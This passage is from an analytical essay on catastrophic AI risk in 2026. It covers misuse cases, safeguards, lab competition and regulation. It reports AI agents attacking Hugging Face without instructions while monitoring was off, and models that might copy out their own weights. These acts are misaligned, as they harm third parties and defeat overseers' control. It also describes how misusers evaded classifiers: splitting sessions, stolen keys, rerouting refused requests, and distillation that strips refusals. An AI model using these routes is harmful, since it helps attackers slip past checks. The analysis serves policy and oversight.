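Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a lone amateur gains information from AI but still lacks the skill to use it, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state program gains relatively less because it is already capable, but even a small improvement there could matter more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before. If so, AI might first increase the danger from a few capable people, and who they work for would matter more than Bostrom's calculation about one person in a million.

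All five of Anthropic's biological cases involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programs, and none involves a known terrorist. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What safeguards have stopped

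Those five cases show what safeguards can do and where they fail. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate programs that check what users ask and what Claude answers. In one case, the classifiers blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher studying bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, which did little more than clerical work and basic planning.

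But in a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help strengthen a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead almost unhindered because they looked like drug research. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such fields, and that the most powerful biological capabilities should be available only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

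Refusals are even less effective when the conversation itself doesn't reveal the harm. The dating personas stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The group in Yemen hid its purpose and divided its work between sessions. Claude blocked many of its requests, but enough got through for the group to continue.

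Anthropic found most of these operations by monitoring whole accounts, which can reveal misuse that isn't visible in single requests. It then banned the accounts. Bans slow attackers down, but persistent users come back. The operator of a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days, and also changed the service to send requests Claude would refuse to a rival's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this change. Other attackers use stolen access keys, so their activity looks like a paying customer's. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign this way.

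Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in which a company copied their abilities. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These results suggest that strict safeguards work, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and the general public can't use Mythos.

All of this depends on the model running on the developer's own computers. Once people can download a capable model's weights, the developer can't see what they do with the model, has no account to ban and can't stop them from training away its refusals. If the Yemeni group had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would never have known. One Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences already used both Claude and a model running on its own network.

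The best guarded models are still more capable than the best downloadable ones, but some companies are working to close that gap. One method is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges that it attributes to a covert distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its models. Anthropic finds that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards, even when few of the exchanges concern biology or hacking. Alibaba is a competitor, so Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible because a company copying a model wants its abilities and has no obligation to copy its refusals.

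The evidence therefore suggests that safeguards on hosted models help to a limited extent. They stop or delay many malicious users, push others towards weaker models and give investigators a chance to notice misuse. For downloaded models, almost all the protection has to come from the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

### Whether frequent misuse predicts a catastrophe

None of the recorded cases comes near a global catastrophe. The loss from the Binance theft, the costliest case, was about a sixteenth of the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in the Delphi study of AI experts, and far below the devastation Bostrom has in mind.

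Small harms sometimes help predict large ones. Insurers and geologists often find that the frequency of events falls in a regular way as their size increases. In the simplest version, the rate of events larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*k*, where a larger *k* means big events are rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves steal at least $6.3 billion once every ten years. A loss of $100 billion is about 16 times as large.

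| Value of *k* | Average time between losses of $100 billion or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 160 years |
| 2 | About 2,500 years |

The answer depends heavily on *k*. Nobody knows its value for crime committed with AI, and AI could change it. Attacks on shared suppliers, for example, might lower it. One of the intrusions in Anthropic's report exposed thousands of organisations through a single software company, and an attacker who wanted destruction instead of money could use the same route.

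The formula also assumes that the same process produces small and large harms. This is reasonable for thefts, up to the limit of what any one target holds, but not for pandemics. Thieves attack often because they get paid, learn from each attempt and can try again the next day. Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would have a much rarer motive, and would need months of laboratory work that AI has so far done little to make easier for novices. We would therefore learn almost nothing about that person's chances of success from a thousand more data thefts.

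Nobody has observed catastrophic misuse of AI or a catastrophic loss of control. People who consider misuse the main danger often point out that it is already happening, whereas loss of control is a theory, but the misuse seen so far has not been catastrophic. People who fear either disaster are extrapolating from modest incidents. These include the break-ins by spies and thieves, which are examples of misuse, and the attack on Hugging Face by agents acting without instructions, which is an example of loss of control.

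The misuse record does at least confirm that the motives exist, while what AI systems will want is still an open question.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign, and argues that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them crucial for defence. An agent that searches for software flaws around the clock is as useful to the company that sells the software as it is to attackers. When the company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it.

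Attackers have gained more in evading detection. Security products recognise malware by its known features, so a new detection used to force spies to spend time and money on new tools. The suspected Russian group had AI agents that checked whether any product detected its malware and rewrote it until none did. Anthropic thinks this could let capable attackers get past detections faster than defenders can write them. Defences that don't depend on recognising a particular program, such as limiting what each account can reach, should hold up better.

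Several of the most valuable defences don't need AI. Segal says that running a stranger's code on a disposable virtual computer would have prevented the job-interview attack at no cost. He also recommends telling employees in advance that they won't be punished for reporting such a mistake, since someone secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet. Binance had strong reasons to take such precautions and plenty of money to pay for them. Schools and small hospitals have much less money and expertise, so they may gain little from defensive AI for years, even if software companies gain a great deal.

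The balance between attack and defence is different in biology, because vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software updates. For now, the difficulty of laboratory work protects people from most would-be attackers better than any defence AI has provided. That protection will weaken if models become better at guiding novices through the work, or if laboratories automate it.

Attackers gain more from AI than defenders do when defenders are slow to act, which is common but not universal. The gap is widest just after a new ability appears, so defenders would benefit most from getting each new model some months before attackers do. A developer can arrange this only by holding back a product that it could already be selling.

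## Evidence on whether competition makes developers take more risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It then dropped the promise, citing competition as one reason. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer loosening a safety commitment because of its rivals. However, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had.

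Nobody can observe how careful a company would have been without rivals, so researchers have to infer it from the rules companies write for themselves, what their employees report, and how the companies behave when a precaution is expensive.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competition to make it too damaging to keep, before any rival had done so.

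Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. Its danger thresholds were so vague that it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had passed one, the American government had done little about AI safety, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

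A company without rivals would also be unable to implement a safeguard that is impossible today, but it could keep its promise by waiting. Competition explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to commit to waiting. Semafor reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong". He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

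Anthropic now makes several promises that depend on its competitors. The most demanding promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic doesn't list the table's last situation, but none of its firm promises to delay covers it.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
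| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No firm delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

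People who fear racing worry most about the last situation. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's policy has much the same effect, because it binds the company most firmly when the company has the least to lose by waiting.

OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it updated the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Under the update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

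The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival had already released an unguarded model that could help design a pathogen, a terrorist could use that model, so OpenAI's refusals would protect fewer people. But a misaligned system adds to the danger no matter how many others exist. If each company's system had an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 19% with two systems and 27% with three. A company that mainly fears losing control therefore has much less justification for relaxing its safeguards when a rival does.

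### Testing time and a disputed reorganisation

The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4, as one would expect in a race. But OpenAI has also automated some of its testing, and automated tests can do the same work in less time, so the shorter reviews aren't necessarily less careful.

Anthropic also changed its schedule in October 2024, extending the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve their methods. This explanation is reasonable and would apply equally to a company with no rivals.

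Another change, from May 2025, is harder to assess. Anthropic decided that the security part of its stricter "ASL-3" standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It first applied ASL-3 protections to a model that same month, which suggests that it may have adjusted the standard to what it could achieve before a launch. Anthropic says that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and that a few dishonest employees add little to it. That explanation does not address the fear that insiders will use AI to seize power.

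The most widely reported and most disputed change at OpenAI concerns its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and adds OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

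According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but the accounts differ on whether this amounts to closing the team. Constantin originally complained in the article that no single team had a full overview any more, and Jain's role partly addresses that. Constantin also connects the change to OpenAI's preparations for selling shares to the public. That would be commercial pressure, but a company with no competitors might also reorganise to please investors.

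### What employees say about the race

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

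Coxon gave few details, and Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he fears that it will, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony is good evidence of how people at Anthropic justify their speed, but it is not good evidence that the company has already dropped a precaution. He had worked there for only four months. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

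Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Veiga attributes a 10% estimate to Coxon, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which quotes the posts, attributes it to Hubinger.

Hubinger's reply is also weaker evidence about competition than the coverage suggested. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A company without rivals could also lack a plan, so his reply is at least as much evidence for MIRI's view that the problem is technical as for the view that racing is to blame.

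His figure is close to one from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked about loss of control leading to this. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Estimates like these are evidence that people are worried, but they are too unstable to show how much of the danger comes from racing.

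Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the danger because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Only the second motive depends on having rivals, since even a monopolist would like to earn money sooner.

Many employees would prefer everyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. One would expect this from people caught in a race they dislike, since a rule for everyone would let them slow down without falling behind. Critics quoted by Axios suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations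 and obtain rules that favour large, established firms. This explanation is more plausible for a corporate campaign than for a researcher who gives up his shares.

### Whether rivals also copy good behaviour

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and its rivals adopt it to avoid looking worse. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

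Anthropic has some evidence that other developers copy its safety measures. It published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's to block biological weapons content, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The timing is consistent with imitation, but the companies had other reasons to act, including the prospect of regulation. Imitation also hasn't kept the policies strict, since both Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their requirements depend on what their rivals do.

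Competition for recruits probably does most to encourage safer practices when outsiders can see those practices. Candidates can compare published policies, but they can't tell whether a company monitors its internal tests. OpenAI left monitoring off in one such test before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and no applicant could have known to choose a rival with better monitoring.

Amodei admits that the strategy also has a drawback, because it works best for the company in front, and staying in front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate. Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead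 for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The best evidence that competition does not always make developers take more risk comes from OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the attack on Hugging Face and to signs that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it looked for evidence that its safeguards worked. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI says the tighter security brought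 "great cost and delays" to its research.

These are real sacrifices in a close contest, and they support the objection that companies, unlike the teams in the racing model, can become much more careful after a frightening incident. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company, and the effect on its schedule seems to have been small. Nolan reports that by 8 September Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model, and that the company had been training a significantly more powerful one since 28 August. OpenAI did not necessarily break its word, because it had paused only particular kinds of training. Anthropic also paused some training while it investigated its own incidents, which made OpenAI's pause less risky commercially.

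Anthropic has also limited the less-protected version of its Mythos 5.1 model to a small number of American organisations, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have sold it more widely.

### Which lapses competition explains

Competition accounts for some of these cases much better than others.

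| Case | Sign of competition | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The company names competitors as a reason | Vague thresholds, weak regulation and safeguards that may be impossible |
| OpenAI allows itself to relax if a rival does | The clause applies only when a rival acts first | A rival's release may leave less for OpenAI's safeguards to protect |
| OpenAI shortens its safety reviews | Faster launches help against rivals | Automated tests take less time |
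| OpenAI leaves its agents unmonitored | Monitoring uses scarce computing power | It thought other work was riskier |
| Anthropic's test computers have internet access | None known | The company and its testing partner misunderstood each other |

The last two cases caused actual harm, and misjudgement explains them at least as well as competition does. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, which turned out to be the wrong choice. A company would be reluctant to admit that it had cut back on monitoring to beat a rival. But Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner could have happened just as easily at a company with no rivals.

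Haste could still explain some of the misjudgements, such as when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the security alert in June. People make that kind of decision more often when they are in a hurry. An investigator could check the company's messages and deadlines for signs of hurry, but nobody has published such evidence.

The record so far therefore supports a narrower claim than Coxon's. Competition makes companies unwilling to promise to stop and gives their employees a reason to keep going despite their fears. It is much less clear that competition caused the safety failures of 2026.

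### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

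Rendall and colleagues see no comparable effort in China, which they judge "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In the United States, they find a story that a race is already under way. Their sources for this include a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Companies may have their own reasons to tell this story, since a firm that is helping its country win has a better case against regulation.

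China's public statements fit this judgement. Veiga reports that in July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned of the need to keep AI from evading human control. This is weak evidence, because a government racing in secret could make the same speech. Chinese companies are also trying hard to catch up, and Anthropic accuses one of them, Alibaba, of covertly copying its models. But a company can want a competitive product without being part of a national effort to build superintelligence first.

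The American government hasn't acted as if speed were all that mattered either. In June 2026, the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic to take two of its best models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to do that to one of its leading companies. The US has also agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In both countries, the evidence for a race between companies is much stronger than the evidence for an all-out race between governments.

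Talk of a race could still start one. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*, in which one country's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another, whose response then seems to confirm the first country's fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final game, in which both countries gain from cooperating, can be used to illustrate this. A country gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

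Let *p* be the probability, in one country's view, that its rival will hold back. If the payoffs are treated as real amounts, for illustration, holding back is worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if

5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1/3.

| Estimated chance that the rival holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
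| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Suppose that both governments begin with an estimate of 50%, so neither races. American politicians then mistakenly announce that China is already racing. If this lowers Washington's estimate to 20%, the United States starts to race. Chinese officials see this, lower their own estimate and start racing too. This can happen even if neither government wants domination. The politicians' claim has now become true, and each government can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

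A false belief has this effect only if each country would prefer restraint when its rival also holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both would still race if the mistake were corrected.

Something similar may happen between companies. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seems to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. Marks says developers in general believe their rivals are less responsible. If every company believes this of all the others, at most one can be right, and the rest are hurrying to beat a rival that is at least as careful as they are.

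## Regulation and control of access under each diagnosis

A law that applied to every developer would let each take precautions without worrying that a rival might skip them. Lawmakers would still have to choose which precautions to require, and the ones usually proposed protect against different dangers.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| User screening | Misuse | Keeps a dangerous model away from people who might attack others with it |
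| Refusal training | Misuse | Teaches the model to turn down harmful requests |
| Security of model weights | Both | Stops thieves from copying the model, and the model from copying itself out |
| Independent audits | Both | Outsiders check the developer's tests and safeguards |
| Evaluation before internal use | Mainly loss of control | Looks for dangerous behaviour before staff put the model to work |
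| Licensing | Both | A licence to sell a model limits misuse, and a licence to train one can also prevent loss of control |
| Incident reporting | Both | Warns officials about small failures before larger ones |

Rules against misuse mostly take effect when outsiders get access. The ransom gang in the hypothetical blackout could not use the agent until the company gave the gang an account, so a regulator could have tested the agent's refusals as late as a week before launch. Loss of control can happen earlier, while the company is training or testing the system. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at launch would not have covered that model.

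Some misuse also starts before a model is released. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and Davidson and his co-authors imagine a coup in which a project's director builds secret loyalties into systems that only the project uses. Evaluation before internal use could reveal such loyalties, but probably not if the evaluators answer to the director.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the most detailed proposal from the head of an AI company. It compares the most capable models to airplanes and calls for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed or make the company withdraw it. To prevent political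 favouritism, the government could use this power only against those four dangers.

The comparison with airplanes fits misuse better than loss of control. An unsafe airliner endangers passengers only once an airline flies it, whereas an AI agent can attack other people's computers during its first tests. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by calling for strong security around model weights and prompt reports of incidents, but the government's main power would be over deployment. He expects governments may need stricter rules if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. He doesn't want to write those rules yet, because he thinks laws that go beyond the evidence often burden companies without addressing the worst risks.

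### The European code

The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet them by following the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with catastrophic risks. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that this threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

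As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Three of these mainly concern misuse, although a model acting by itself could also hack or manipulate people. The drafters clearly wrote the chapter for both dangers. They define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is much broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI could shut down its agents in July but had failed to direct them, so the incident arguably fits the European definition, though not the report's.

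The code also applies before release, though less strictly. During development, companies run lighter checks, which can be automated, at points they choose in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or a model gets access to new tools. They must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market. Companies also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, including risks from both their own use and their customers' use. But a research model that a company never sells might get only the lighter checks, even if the company runs hundreds of copies of it internally every day.

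The security rules class the model itself as a possible insider threat, along with industrial spies, disgruntled employees and senior managers. Companies must run models in isolated environments to make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights. They must also prepare for any outside attackers they expect, and at least for a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A state intelligence service has far more resources than such a group.

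The code lists managers as a threat because they might steal or sabotage a model. If a chief executive who is authorized to use the model used it to seize power, that would not breach its security. The code mentions the concentration of power only among examples that companies should consider when they look for further risks, so someone who mainly fears an AI-assisted coup would find little protection in it.

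Before a sale, qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the company can't find suitable testers. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what a criminal could do after getting round the refusals (misuse) and what the model can do if it stops restraining itself (loss of control). The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas METR had six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

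When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report to the EU's AI Office depends on the harm.

| What the model contributed to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

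These deadlines start on the day the company learns its model was involved, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing. Uuk and colleagues warn that after the most severe losses of control, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it, so they consider monitoring and incident reports necessary but not enough. Reports are more reliable against misuse, because criminals repeat methods that work and a regulator can warn the next target.

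Uuk and colleagues also argue that regulators might neglect loss of control unintentionally. Its causes are more complicated than those of misuse, so good evidence takes longer to gather even if the danger is equally large. A regulator that demands the same standard of proof for every risk will therefore act on misuse first. Uuk and colleagues recommend adjusting the standard without taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence. Some tests, such as those of how well a model persuades people, help assess both risks, because either a fraudster or the model itself could use that ability.

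### California's disclosure law

California approved *SB 53* on 29 September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces the law to the governor's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. After the veto, a working group recommended that the state begin with transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 follows that advice.

The law's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than Bostrom's. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the risk can come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A company can do the first three without having any customers. A summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss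 of control over a model among the risks that companies must plan for, so legislators considered both misuse and loss of control.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and developers must publish a report before they deploy a new model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

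This last duty is unusual because it addresses loss of control where it is most likely to begin. But a whole episode can fit within the three months between summaries. OpenAI's staff saw the first warnings in late May and shut the agents down on 19 July. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but again only after someone has noticed them.

The weak point of SB 53 is enforcement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Independent researchers can try to get round a public model's refusals and publish what they find, but usually only employees can see how an unreleased model behaves. The law does require large developers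 to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Anthropic supported the law in 2025, when Amodei thought the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules, but he now thinks disclosure is no longer enough.

### The American order of June 2026

The American government's strongest intervention so far targeted misuse. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans.

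The government did not publish the order or tell Anthropic exactly what the problem was. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. That explanation and the order's focus on foreigners both suggest that the government was worried about misuse. The order offered little protection against loss of control, since an American engineer could apparently still run either model inside the company.

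The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Export laws traditionally cover the transfer of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the department extended them to the mere use of a model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

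The episode shows that a government can remove a hosted model from the market with one letter, far faster than a legislature could act. But officials named no public standard, so other developers couldn't learn which weakness to fix. People who fear that rulers will misuse AI can also object that an official who can secretly decide which companies may sell their best models could use that power to reward friends.

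ARI (2026) and its allies made a similar complaint about the voluntary federal framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In a September letter to the President, they objected that the framework was confidential and gave the government priority access to models, and they asked the White House to publish it. Testing models before release is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but a government planning to misuse AI would also want early, secret access.

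People who worry about a seizure of power want rules that restrain governments as well as companies. Amodei, for example, proposes that fully autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. That would address his fear of a drone army that obeys unlawful commands. Screening customers and training models to refuse hackers would not reduce that danger.

### The White House accord

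On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord therefore applies to existing models and is not specifically about the far more capable systems that MIRI fears.

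Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, which are mostly misuse risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

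The accord therefore addresses both dangers, and it applies during training as well as after release. In principle, this makes it better suited to guarding against loss of control than a rule that takes effect only at release.

However, the accord creates no legal duties for the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation in response to a run of alarming failures. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

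In early December, the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

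No date says when the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined a single model.

Those who blame competition would find the accord useful but fragile. Six rivals promised the same precautions together, so none has to adopt them before the others. But each company chooses its own auditor, and a company racing to launch has a reason to prefer a quick, lenient one. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would authorise and inspect any private organisations that test models. Auditors would then have more to lose by approving a dangerous model, although the government would need enough experts to judge their work. The European code also depends on having enough experts. Those who led its drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the Commission to change its hiring rules so that it could compete for staff.

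### The dispute over open weights

The diagnoses conflict most sharply over open weights. User screening, account bans and the June order all depend on a company being able to cut off access, which nobody can do once people have downloaded a model.

People who fear misuse by terrorists and criminals have a strong case for restricting the publication of model weights, especially because attackers can train away a downloaded model's refusals. Under the European code, safeguards must suit the way a company releases its model and withstand attempts to retrain it, and one listed precaution is to withhold the weights at first. A company that wants to publish its weights therefore has to assume, when judging the risk, that somebody will remove the refusals.

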